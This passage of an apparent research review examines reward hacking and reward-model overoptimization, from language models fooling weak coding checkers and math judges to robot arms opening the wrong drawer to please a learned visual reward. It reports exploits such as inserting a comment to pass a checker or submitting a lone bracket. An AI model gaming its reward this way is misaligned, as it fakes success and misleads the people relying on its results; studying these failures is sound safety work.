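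They also calculated the effect of replacing the reward model during training. If k successive reward models each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the final gain rises by b × d × log k. In a physical run, true reward should therefore start to fall later if someone keeps correcting the reward function than if it stays fixed, whatever the sample budget.

### The same decline without a reward model

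Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model. These methods train the policy directly to favour the better answer in each pair of a fixed dataset, and the policy writes no new answers during training. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the ones in the dataset. With loose limits on divergence, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse.

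Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The evidence that true reward rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

This decline can't come from the policy trying an exploit and being rewarded for it. Rafailov and colleagues explain it with an example in which there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data compare A with B twice. A wins one comparison and B wins the other. A policy that chooses A and B half the time each satisfies the training objective, but a policy that always chooses C, which appears in no comparison, satisfies it equally well. Training can therefore move a policy towards behaviour it has never tried, and the number of episodes does not limit this drift. A robot that trains repeatedly on stored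 episodes might drift in a similar way, though these experiments did not include robots.

### How much true reward the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of reward-model data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one that combines their limits on divergence and data. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

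√min(log M, K).

The proof covers the two limits separately, in the model with normally distributed rewards. For the limit based on divergence, the starting policy's choices are independent of the rewards, so the reward of whatever it picks is a normal draw with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then shows that a policy K nats away can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives the limit already mentioned, σ√(2K).

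A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers. It provides no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside it gives an average reward. The policy therefore cannot expect to do better than the best answer in the dataset. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, this limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come close to these limits. They use the comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers completely, then pick the highest-ranked answer from a random subset small enough to stay within the divergence budget. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

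To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers per question and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 percent for a line in √M and 57 percent for a line in M. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the √log M fit dropped to around 95 percent.

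A line in log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, at 99.0 percent, so that test is stronger evidence of slow growth than of the square root. Results for the larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. Growth is slow in either case. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40 percent. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. They also measured the height of the peak, not how quickly true reward falls after it.

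For a robot, M is the number of comparisons used to train the visual reward, not the number of robot episodes. With a fixed reward, more practice can increase K but not M. Suppose a general reward model learned from 300,000 comparisons, and one in a thousand was relevant to opening drawers. Ignoring constant factors, the data would support about log 300, or 5.7 nats, of useful divergence. Best-of-300 reaches only 4.7 nats, so it would stop short of that limit. A much longer run could pass 5.7 nats, after which further divergence would bring no more true reward. This is the hypothesis in mathematical form, but p is unknown for any real visual reward, and robot outcomes are not independent normal draws.

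### When a policy hardly ever tries the exploit

The curves don't show how a policy finds an exploit, which proved difficult for the models in *Investigating reward hacking*, a study by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The group built about 750 coding problems whose automatic checkers had 26 kinds of deliberate weakness. For example, adding a particular comment to the program could fool one of the simplest checkers. The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of the training. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the weak checker had missed.

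The checkers were equally weak with every prompt, so a flawed reward was not enough to produce much exploitation. Lack of ability was probably not the main obstacle. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, a larger Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the exploits of 13 other kinds when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects that learning was slow because the models were less likely to use exploits unless asked. If so, slow discovery can limit exploitation even when a model is capable of the exploit.

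By contrast, when Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with exploitable rewards, both models reliably learned to exploit them.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of discovery by changing the base rate. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 sampled answers fell into the 14 types of worthless answer they tracked. In the control runs, which started from that low rate, no exploitation developed within 300 training steps of 256 answers each.

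They then added worthless answers to the policy's initial training examples, so that it began reinforcement learning with higher base rates. On hard problems, exploitation developed in 12 of 21 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to spread was the one with the highest *exposure*, meaning its base rate multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The exploit with the highest acceptance rate spread first in only 6. The number of steps before exploitation developed was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for an exploit before the exploit's rate clearly rose, meaning by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

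This is the strongest evidence here for the rarity and stopping claims, because the experiment changed how often the policy tried each exploit but left the judge unchanged. *Countdown-Code* (2026) provides similar evidence. Exploitation started earlier in three small models when their initial training data contained more examples of it. *SimHack* is a partial exception, since a higher initial rate of exploitation did not always lead to an earlier onset in its coding tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes an ongoing disagreement over whether reinforcement learning amplifies exploits or trained models mostly repeat the starting model's errors.

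Lyu and colleagues also found that exploitation developed only on hard problems. Their algorithm scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so an accepted exploit counts for more when the others fail. In the first steps, an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. A robot that rarely succeeds may be vulnerable for the same reason if its algorithm scores episodes against one another. In some runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more often replaced the first one 10 to 130 steps later. A short run could therefore end with a mild exploit that a longer run would have replaced.

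### From written answers to robot episodes

Comparing these sample counts directly with a robot's would suggest that even a common exploit might not have time to spread on a physical robot, though the comparison may be misleading. A 300-episode run has only slightly more samples than one of Lyu and colleagues' training steps. If the robot opens the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent of episodes, it will do so about 42 times in 300 episodes, far fewer than the 234 to 804 rewards that came before a clear rise in the language model. In the 5,040 episodes of Luo and colleagues' simulated runs, the same rate gives about 710.

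But those counts come from one model and one set of training settings. A larger learning rate would make each reward change the policy more, and a robot can train on a stored episode many times. An update can also begin to strengthen an exploit long before an evaluation detects a rise of 5 percentage points. Gao and colleagues' curves avoid this problem by using divergence instead of samples, but they don't show how far a robot's policy would diverge from its initial policy in a given number of episodes.

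Divergence is hard to compare between language models and robots. A written answer consists of many choices of words or parts of words, and a robot episode consists of many motor commands. In both cases, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over the situations that arise under the new policy. The physics of the workspace doesn't add to the divergence, because it is the same for the old and new policies.

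Suppose a robot draws each motor command from a normal distribution, and training shifts the average command by 0.3 standard deviations. Each decision adds 0.3²/2, or 0.045 nats, to the divergence. An episode with 100 decisions has a divergence of 4.5 nats, close to that of best-of-300 sampling. If the controller sends commands ten times as often, with the same shift and fresh noise each time, the divergence rises to 45 nats, although the arm may move in nearly the same way. Halving the standard deviation of the noise while keeping the physical shift the same quadruples the divergence. If a policy has no randomness, any change to its commands makes the divergence infinite.

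The divergence also depends on how the policy produces a movement. Luo and colleagues' policy turns random noise into a movement in five steps, and their training method treats each step as a decision. The divergence can therefore include changes to the intermediate steps that have no effect on the arm, so a peak in true reward at 10 nats in a language model does not imply one at the same divergence for this robot.

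The proxies also differ in their training data. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on answers from the same policy they later optimized, so the data included its typical mistakes. A general visual reward usually hasn't been trained on a new robot's common mistakes, so it may misjudge them from the first episode, before the policy has changed. If so, a short run would offer less protection than the language-model curves suggest.

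The general shape of the curves carries over to robots. If a small sample budget keeps a robot close to its starting policy, and the reward is reasonably good there, true reward will probably still be rising when training stops. In that case, we should expect no decline during a physical run, even with a reward that would fail later. With a poor enough reward, true reward could peak so early that even a short run passes the peak. We can't tell from the curves how many episodes that would take. The curves also show averages over many questions, while a robot often practises a single task, where true reward may fluctuate as it did for the riddle.

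The curves also don't show how often a policy exploits its reward, since exploits can become more common even while true reward is rising. Finding exploits requires counting each kind of outcome separately during training, which is much easier in a simulator than on a physical robot.

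## Simulator experiments: exploitation measured during robot training

A simulator makes this counting easy because it tracks the position of every object. Researchers can also change one part of a training run, keep the rest the same, and see how the outcomes change.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured exploitation of rewards written as formulas. They trained policies in four simulators, which covered road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and the Atari game Riverraid. None involved a robot arm. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each with a known fault, and varied the resources available to the policy.

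Pan and colleagues gave network size the most attention, varying the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the network grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. One proxy rewarded high average speed on a highway when the real aim was short journeys. Policies with small networks let a car merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the other traffic a little, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed but also the average journey time, because the car never got onto the highway.

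Finer control of acceleration also lowered true reward in the traffic simulator, and more frequent testing for infections lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulator. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in Riverraid, with a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly. True reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell, so a short run would have ended before the decline. This fits the growth claim, though only for one proxy in a video game. Enlarging the network instead did not lower true reward with either of their two Riverraid proxies.

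They also compared policies from the first 1 percent of training with the policies that later earned the most proxy reward. The correlation between proxy and true reward was weaker in the later policies but usually still high. A strong correlation in early episodes is therefore poor evidence that the proxy will remain reliable in a longer run.

A small sample budget limits how much a robot can train, but the robot can still have a large network, precise motors and good cameras from its first episode. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, improvements of that kind were enough to make exploitation worse.

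### A reward that ignores which drawer the instruction names

The experiments by Luo and colleagues are much closer to the hypothesis, because they trained a robot arm against a learned visual reward. Their main experiments trained all 252 million parameters of the network that generates the arm's movements. Training ran for 40 rounds of 126 episodes, and in each episode the arm tried to open the middle drawer. Robometer scored eight frames from each attempt, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward. PPO updated the policy in each round.

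Control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of episodes, but with a true reward from the simulator: the fraction of the required 54 mm that the middle drawer had opened. Luo and colleagues also tried RoboReward and the reward formula that Robometer's developers recommend for reinforcement learning. After 5,040 episodes, the starting policy's rates of 17.2 percent success and 14.1 percent wrong-drawer failures had changed as follows, in percentage points:

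| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's recommended formula | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True reward (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by between 9.2 and 13.5 points. The average increase was 9.2 points larger than in the five control runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.4 to 13.0. Three further runs with each reward gave similar results. The control runs show that practice alone, which might make a robot better at opening all drawers, explains little of the increase.

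Exploitation grew here without overoptimization, since the success rate also rose, from 17 to 27 percent. An engineer who tracked only that rate would have had no reason to stop training.

The usual test of a reward model, AUROC, would not have revealed the problem either. It measures how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's episodes, Robometer's AUROC was 85 percent overall but only 54 percent against wrong-drawer failures, where chance is 50 percent. The overall figure was still high because only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-drawer failures, and Robometer ranked successes above the other 352 about 91 percent of the time.

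Luo and colleagues then rescored stored episodes with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every kind of drawer episode scored close to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, episodes where the arm had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those where it had opened the top one. Robometer's scores reflected that the task was to open a drawer, but mostly not which drawer the instruction named. More practice cannot correct such an error while the reward model stays fixed.

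### How exploitation grew over 5,040 episodes

Luo and colleagues tracked exploitation during training for a second starting policy, the *warm start*. This policy worked on a different drawer layout and had already trained against both RoboReward and Robometer. It succeeded in 23.0 percent of episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6 percent. Five runs continued its training against Robometer. Another five used a corrected reward, which multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a success classifier trained on outcomes from the simulator. The table shows average changes from the warm start, in percentage points.

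| Training episodes | Divergence per decision with Robometer, in nats | Success with Robometer | Wrong-drawer failures with Robometer | Wrong-drawer failures with the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,260 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| 2,520 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| 3,780 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| 5,040 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | −0.6 |

These results come closest to a dose-response curve for the hypothesis, but the early points are very uncertain. The final increase is 3.8 points, with a confidence interval of ±3.0, so the true increase could be below 1 point or almost 7. The first increase, 0.7 points, is about 18 extra wrong-drawer failures in 2,560 test episodes. Unless its confidence interval is much narrower than the final one, the data are also compatible with no change or a small decrease after 1,260 episodes.

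The four points aren't independent evidence of a trend, because they come from the same five runs on the same 512 test scenes, and Luo and colleagues compared all of them with a single evaluation of the warm start. If that evaluation happened to find unusually few wrong-drawer failures, all four increases are too large.

Taken at face value, the increase is roughly proportional to divergence, at between 1.5 and 2 points per nat at every checkpoint, with no sign of a threshold like the ones Pan and colleagues found. Linear interpolation from zero to the first checkpoint gives an increase of less than 0.2 points after 300 episodes. The robot would still open the wrong drawer about 50 times, because it did so often from the start, but any increase from training would be too small to detect. This supports a limited form of the stopping claim, that the small budget would keep the exploit from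 growing, though the exploit would still occur.

The same budget would also prevent most of the learning. By the same linear extrapolation, success would rise by about 0.3 points in 300 episodes, too little to be useful. Learning was slow partly by design, because the algorithm adjusted its learning rate to keep each update close to a set divergence. Physical robots need algorithms that learn more from each episode, and these may also amplify the exploit faster.

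For a physical run, the gain in success may therefore predict the rise in wrong-drawer failures better than the number of episodes does. By the end of training, these failures had risen by about 0.45 points for each point of success gained in the warm-start runs, and by slightly more than one point for the first starting policy. If a physical robot gained 8 points of success in 300 episodes in the same way, we should expect wrong-drawer failures to rise by several points, not 0.2. We don't know whether the ratio would hold for faster algorithms.

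Successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together because both replaced attempts that had achieved little. Luo and colleagues compared the same test scenes before and after the Robometer runs and found that 302 failures of other kinds had become successes and 189 had become wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures had become successes.

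### Choosing among 24 options

A much simpler learner exploited Robometer far more. In a second set of experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a *selector*, which picked one of 24 fixed sequences of random noise for the policy to turn into movements. With some sequences the robot tended to open the middle drawer, and with others the upper one, so the selector could change the robot's behaviour just by changing how often it picked each sequence.

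In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 test episodes and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on the true reward from the same start reached 54 successes and 1 wrong-drawer failure, so good options were available. Across all five drawer runs with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 18 to 83 percent of test episodes. This is full overoptimization because the true reward fell.

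Luo and colleagues do not give the number of training episodes for that run. They count 4,464 episodes across the five drawer runs, an average of 893 per run, so all five together used fewer episodes than a single run of the full policy. Successes make up 45 percent of those episodes, but the Robometer selectors succeeded only about a fifth of the time before training and 7 percent after it. The count therefore seems to include episodes from the control selectors, so the average probably overestimates what each Robometer selector needed.

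A physical robot can run several hundred episodes. With a budget of 300, the selector would try each of the 24 options about 12 times, which should be enough to identify the ones that Robometer scores highly. The selector only had to learn 24 preferences, and the exploit was already among the options, so it didn't need to discover a new movement or adjust millions of parameters. Luo and colleagues based this set-up on an existing method for improving a fixed robot policy through its noise, so a laboratory might run something similar on hardware.

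The selectors are also evidence that a divergence in nats means little by itself. They ended about 2.07 nats from their starting point, roughly the same divergence as choosing evenly among 3 of the 24 options. The full policy moved 2.15 nats at each of the 75 decisions in an episode, or about 160 nats in total, but its wrong-drawer failures rose by only 3.8 points.

Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of all 20 selector runs. These runs covered two tasks and included a second reward model, LIV, which compares the last image with the instruction. None of the six drawer runs with LIV showed a clear increase.

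The preparation of the warm start suggests that exploitation can also grow without new practice. The last stage was an offline update of 600 training steps, which gave more weight to stored episodes that Robometer scored highly. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 1 in 32 test episodes before the update to 7 in 32 after it. These counts are small, and Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.05. If the effect is real, counting the episodes a robot collects would not reveal it, because the robot collected none during the update.

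### Predicting which failure will grow

The tilt, which reweights the starting policy's episodes by their reward, predicts that a failure will become more common if it earns more reward than the episodes it replaces. Luo and colleagues designed their stacking task to test this prediction before training.

The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube of nearly the same red. Its starting policy was trained on 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it chose between the cubes mainly by position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that exploitation would increase when the decoy was in the second position and decrease when the target was there.

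Both predictions were correct. With the decoy in the second position, wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of episodes. After Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, the same training reduced wrong-object stacks from 18 percent to zero and raised success to 88 percent. In a third arrangement, the decoy was in the second position but was blue in half of the episodes. Wrong-object stacks again fell to zero, because Robometer could distinguish the blue cube from the target and the policy applied the same position preference to both decoys.

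All of these runs lasted 5,040 episodes, but the exploit multiplied in one arrangement and disappeared in the other two. More training increases exploitation only if the reward favours the exploit over the behaviour it displaces. A physical robot in either of those two arrangements would have done worse with a small sample budget, because stopping early would have preserved mistakes that further training removed.

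In all nine studies of the full policy, comparing average scores correctly predicted whether a learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. Among the drawer selectors trained on Robometer, this comparison correlated at 0.80 with the measured change in wrong-object failures, while the ability to rank successes above wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10.

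The tilt predicted the size of the changes less reliably. For the first drawer policy, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points, and they rose by 10.2 over all eight Robometer runs. For the warm start, it predicted a rise of 3.9 points, and the actual rise was 3.8. With the corrected reward, it predicted that success would rise by 27.7 points, nearly twice the 15.5 that training achieved. These calculations also used the reward gain from completed training, so they don't predict how many episodes an exploit takes to grow.

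### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues tested some of these policies on a Franka Research 3, a commercial robot arm, with a full-scale copy of the simulated drawers. They did not train any policy on the robot, so the trials show whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to hardware, but not how quickly a physical robot would learn it.

Each condition had 120 trials. The trained conditions had three policies with 40 trials each.

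| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer produced 14.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than training on the true reward (confidence interval 4.2 to 25.0). All three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any non-Robometer policy. The exploit did not depend on faulty simulator physics, since a physical arm can also open the wrong drawer. The untrained policy already did so in one attempt in twelve, so the claim that such exploits are rare is false for this robot and this reward.

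Robometer also scored real footage incorrectly. On the 120 trials from before reinforcement learning, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and all trials 0.10. In the simulator, successes had scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures. With the physical scores, the tilt's approximation for weak optimization predicts that wrong-drawer failures would grow about 1.6 times as fast as successes, whereas with the simulated scores it predicts that successes would grow faster. The physical estimate uses only 13 successes and 10 wrong-drawer failures, but it gives no reason to expect milder exploitation than in the simulator if this arm trained against Robometer directly.

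An earlier experiment with the warm start gave results in the same direction, but they were inconclusive. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 22.5 percent of trials before training, 37.5 percent after training on Robometer and 17.5 percent after training on the true reward. With 40 trials for each policy, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Many physical experiments are no larger, so one that shows no increase in exploitation may have had too few trials to detect it.

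### Removing the reward for the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues removed most of the exploitation without shortening the run. After each simulated episode, they put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original position, redrew the eight frames and gave them to Robometer, so an attempt that had opened only the upper drawer appeared to have opened nothing. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes stayed above 0.6.

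After 5,040 episodes with this reward, drawer success had risen by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where exploitation had occurred with Robometer, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the physical arm, policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. Redrawing the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the extra rendering does not explain the improvement.

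Luo and colleagues also tried a cruder correction that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, but it failed. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far, so the rule withheld reward from nearly all of them. After training, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 episodes.

These runs used the full simulated budget, so a large number of episodes is not enough to cause exploitation. However, the method needs a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, and a physical robot has no equivalent way to redraw what its camera recorded.

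### When the robot earns reward without ever succeeding

Success rose in all of the full-policy drawer runs on Robometer, but it never rose when Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, they describe asking a general vision-language model at every time step whether the robot had finished, and using the answer as the reward. Over five runs, the robot collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

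Their other measurements may explain this. On clips from three successful demonstrations of this task, the model classified 5.3 percent of the unfinished clips as successful, but only 0.6 percent of the finished ones. A robot rewarded more often for failure than for success has almost nothing to learn from except mistaken rewards. Training may then have no early period free of exploitation, so a small sample budget may offer no protection.

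Querying the model at every step also gives it many chances to be wrong in each episode. Episodes in these tasks last at most 100 steps, so 300 episodes could contain 30,000 judgements instead of 300. Gumbsch and colleagues consider such frequent queries impractical for real robots, and their main experiments queried the model only once, at the end of each episode. If simulated robots receive more judgements per episode than physical ones, they may exploit their rewards more for that reason, rather than because they train for more episodes.

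To reduce false positives, they rewrote the instruction given to the model. A second model proposed new wordings, and they kept those that produced fewer false positives on the demonstrations. For a task in which the robot puts a can in a container, false positives fell from 26.1 percent to zero, but the share of finished clips that the model recognised also fell, from 100 percent to 69 percent. Policies trained with the new wording succeeded more often. The zero rate doesn't rule out false positives during training, because the unfinished clips came from demonstrations that went on to succeed and contained none of the mistakes that a policy in training might make.

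Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a physical Franka arm to put a lid on a pot, with three runs for each reward. After about 100 episodes, the success rate with the original instruction was about 20 percent lower than with the improved one. They attribute the difference to frequent false positives. This is some evidence that a faulty reward can damage training even when the robot has very few physical episodes. But they report only success rates, which don't show whether the robot learned to seek the false positives or just learned slowly from unreliable feedback.

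An earlier experiment shows that the second explanation is realistic. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, false positives slowed learning even though they occurred at random and so gave the policy no particular behaviour to exploit.

### Reading success curves from other simulators

Several other studies plot true success during simulated training, but a fall in the curve need not mean exploitation. Gumbsch and colleagues found that success in their simulated tabletop tasks peaked at around 60 to 80 percent and then declined slightly even with the true reward, and they suspect instability in the learning algorithm. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports that success on some tasks in LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks, dropped as soon as training began. It links these dips to exploration, since the robot was trying actions that its original policy would have avoided. Without a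 control run on the true reward, one could mistake either pattern for exploitation.

Some simulated results also go against the expectation that long training leads a policy to wherever its reward is least accurate. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), policies trained for about 768,000 time steps in ManiSkill3, another simulator, reached 55 percent success with a combination of three learned rewards and 61 percent with the true reward. In a test on 80 episodes, the learned rewards were more accurate for the policy trained by reinforcement learning than for the starting policy. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.80 for the reward that detects completion and from 0.87 to 0.95 for the progress reward. These overall figures could still hide a particular exploit that grew during training, just as an overall figure hid Robometer's problem with the wrong drawer.

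Exploitation can also be rare after simulated training. In *Agentic-VLA* (2026), 12 percent of failures on LIBERO were episodes in which the robot got a high progress score without completing the task. On the longest group of tasks, the trained policy succeeded in about 98 percent of episodes. If 12 percent of the failures there were also exploits, about one episode in 400 was an exploit. A physical robot with the same rate would probably show no exploits in a 100-episode evaluation, regardless of its training budget.

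The reward model's training can also make a large difference. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a reward model on expert videos alone, robots exploited it substantially more, because scenes that merely looked close to the goal got inflated scores. Removing the model's written reasoning instead made its scores flatter and noisier, and in more of the failed runs the robot had too little signal to learn from. Two laboratories with different reward models could therefore see very different amounts of exploitation even if their robots practised for the same number of episodes.

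## Training records: how much practice physical robots get

Reports of training on physical robots confirm one part of the hypothesis, that sample budgets are small. Each full-policy run in *CriticHack* gave the simulated arm 5,040 episodes, whereas a single physical robot often gets a few hundred and sometimes fewer than 50.

Five systems are documented well enough to compare. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) released software for training robot arms directly on hardware. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended it into HIL-SERL, which lets a person take over the arm in the middle of an episode. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained four robots without demonstrations.

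The other two systems improve policies that can already do part of the task. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSRL, which leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it, much like the selector in *CriticHack*. *ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) started from a *vision-language-action model*, a network pretrained on robot data that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

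| Run | Practice on the robot | Source of reward | Human help | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, circuit-board insertion | 20 minutes | Gripper position | 20 demonstrations | – | 100% |
| SERL, cable routing | 31 minutes | Image classifier | 20 demonstrations | – | 100% |
| HIL-SERL, memory-card insertion | 1.5 hours, at least 320 episodes | Image classifier | 20 demonstrations, corrections | – | 100% |
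| HIL-SERL, timing belt | 6 hours, at least 540 episodes | Image classifier | 20 demonstrations, corrections | – | 100% |
| HIL-SERL, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours, 500 episodes | A person's verdict | 30 demonstrations | – | 100% |
| DayDreamer, four-legged robot | 1 hour | Formula using body sensors | No demonstrations | Lying on its back | Walking |
| DayDreamer, UR5 arm | 8 hours | Formula using gripper and bin | No demonstrations | – | 2.5 objects moved per minute |
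| DSRL, some of its tasks | Under 50 episodes | – | Policy trained on demonstrations | 20% | 90% |
| ConRFT, opening a drawer | 15 minutes | Image classifier | 20 demonstrations, corrections | 30% | 100% |
| ConRFT, average of eight tasks | 49 minutes | Image classifier | 20 to 30 demonstrations, corrections | 39% | 96% |

A dash marks a missing figure. SERL and HIL-SERL start with an untrained policy, so their success rates before training were presumably close to zero.

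Most of these researchers report training time in hours, and some of the episode counts here are calculated from time steps. The memory-card run had 32,000 time steps, with at most 100 per episode, so it had at least 320 episodes. The trained arm needed about 48 steps per insertion, so the run had at most about 670 episodes if earlier ones were no shorter. The same reasoning gives 540 to 1,500 episodes for the timing-belt run. Every Jenga episode lasted exactly 20 steps, so the 10,000-step run had 500 episodes. Chen and colleagues report 80 to 120 episodes in a typical session of 45 to 60 minutes.

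Simulated runs therefore had roughly ten times as many episodes as the Jenga run and a hundred times as many as the fastest DSRL runs. The gap is smaller if we count decisions. At 75 decisions per episode, a *CriticHack* run contained 378,000, which is 3.5 times the 108,000 in the timing-belt run. HIL-SERL's classifier labels the current camera images as success or failure. If it does so at every step, even the 90-minute memory-card run gave it 32,000 chances to mislabel them.

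### Learning from the same step many times

PPO, the algorithm in *CriticHack*, learns from a batch of episodes and then needs a new batch from the updated policy. Physical robots rarely collect enough data for this, so the systems in the table use *off-policy* algorithms, which can also learn from actions that an older policy or a person chose.

The robot stores each time step as a *transition* (s, a, r, s′): the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. The store is called a *replay buffer*. A second network, the *critic*, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. For each update, the learner draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer and moves the critic's estimates towards

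r + γ × Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the current policy would take next. It then adjusts the policy to prefer actions that the critic rates highly. Wu and colleagues add a step by training the policy on episodes that a learned world model imagines from the stored data.

Old transitions remain useful because the result of an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. Suppose a drawer opens on the 60th step of an episode. The first updates raise the critic's value estimate for that step. Later updates raise the estimate for the step before it, then the one before that, until the estimates have risen for the whole approach to the handle. The robot can therefore learn how to begin an attempt from stored data, without making another attempt.

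The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of gradient updates for each new step of experience. SERL describes its ratio as high, with several updates per step, but gives no figure. HIL-SERL and ConRFT report no ratio. DayDreamer has no fixed ratio because its learner runs continuously while the robot moves.

Chen and colleagues use batches of 256 transitions, half of them from the robot's own practice. Even at one update per step, the learner would draw 128 of the robot's transitions for every new one it stored, so it would use each about 128 times on average. Earlier transitions get more use because they enter the buffer sooner, when it holds few others. In a run of 3,000 steps, the learner would draw a transition from step 100 about 128 × log(3,000/100), or 435, times, but one from the halfway point only 89 times.

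If the reward model mistook an early failure for a success, the learner would train on that mistake hundreds of times. An exploit might therefore spread in a robot after far fewer false successes than in Lyu and colleagues' language model, which collected at least 234 before an exploit clearly spread. However, repeating one false success is less informative than seeing many different ones.

Wagenmaker and colleagues' DSRL also gets more from each attempt because different noise inputs can lead the original policy to make the same movement. Once the robot has tried that movement, DSRL can use the result to estimate the value of all the inputs that produce it, including ones the robot has never used.

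### How people shorten the search

A success classifier gives an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from, because the reward stays at zero until the robot happens to finish the task. Demonstrations put successful transitions in the buffer before the first episode. SERL and HIL-SERL draw half of every batch from human data, so the learner keeps training on successes even while the robot is failing.

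The HIL-SERL researchers measured how much this matters by removing the human help from three tasks:

| Human help | Memory-card insertion | Car dashboard assembly | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

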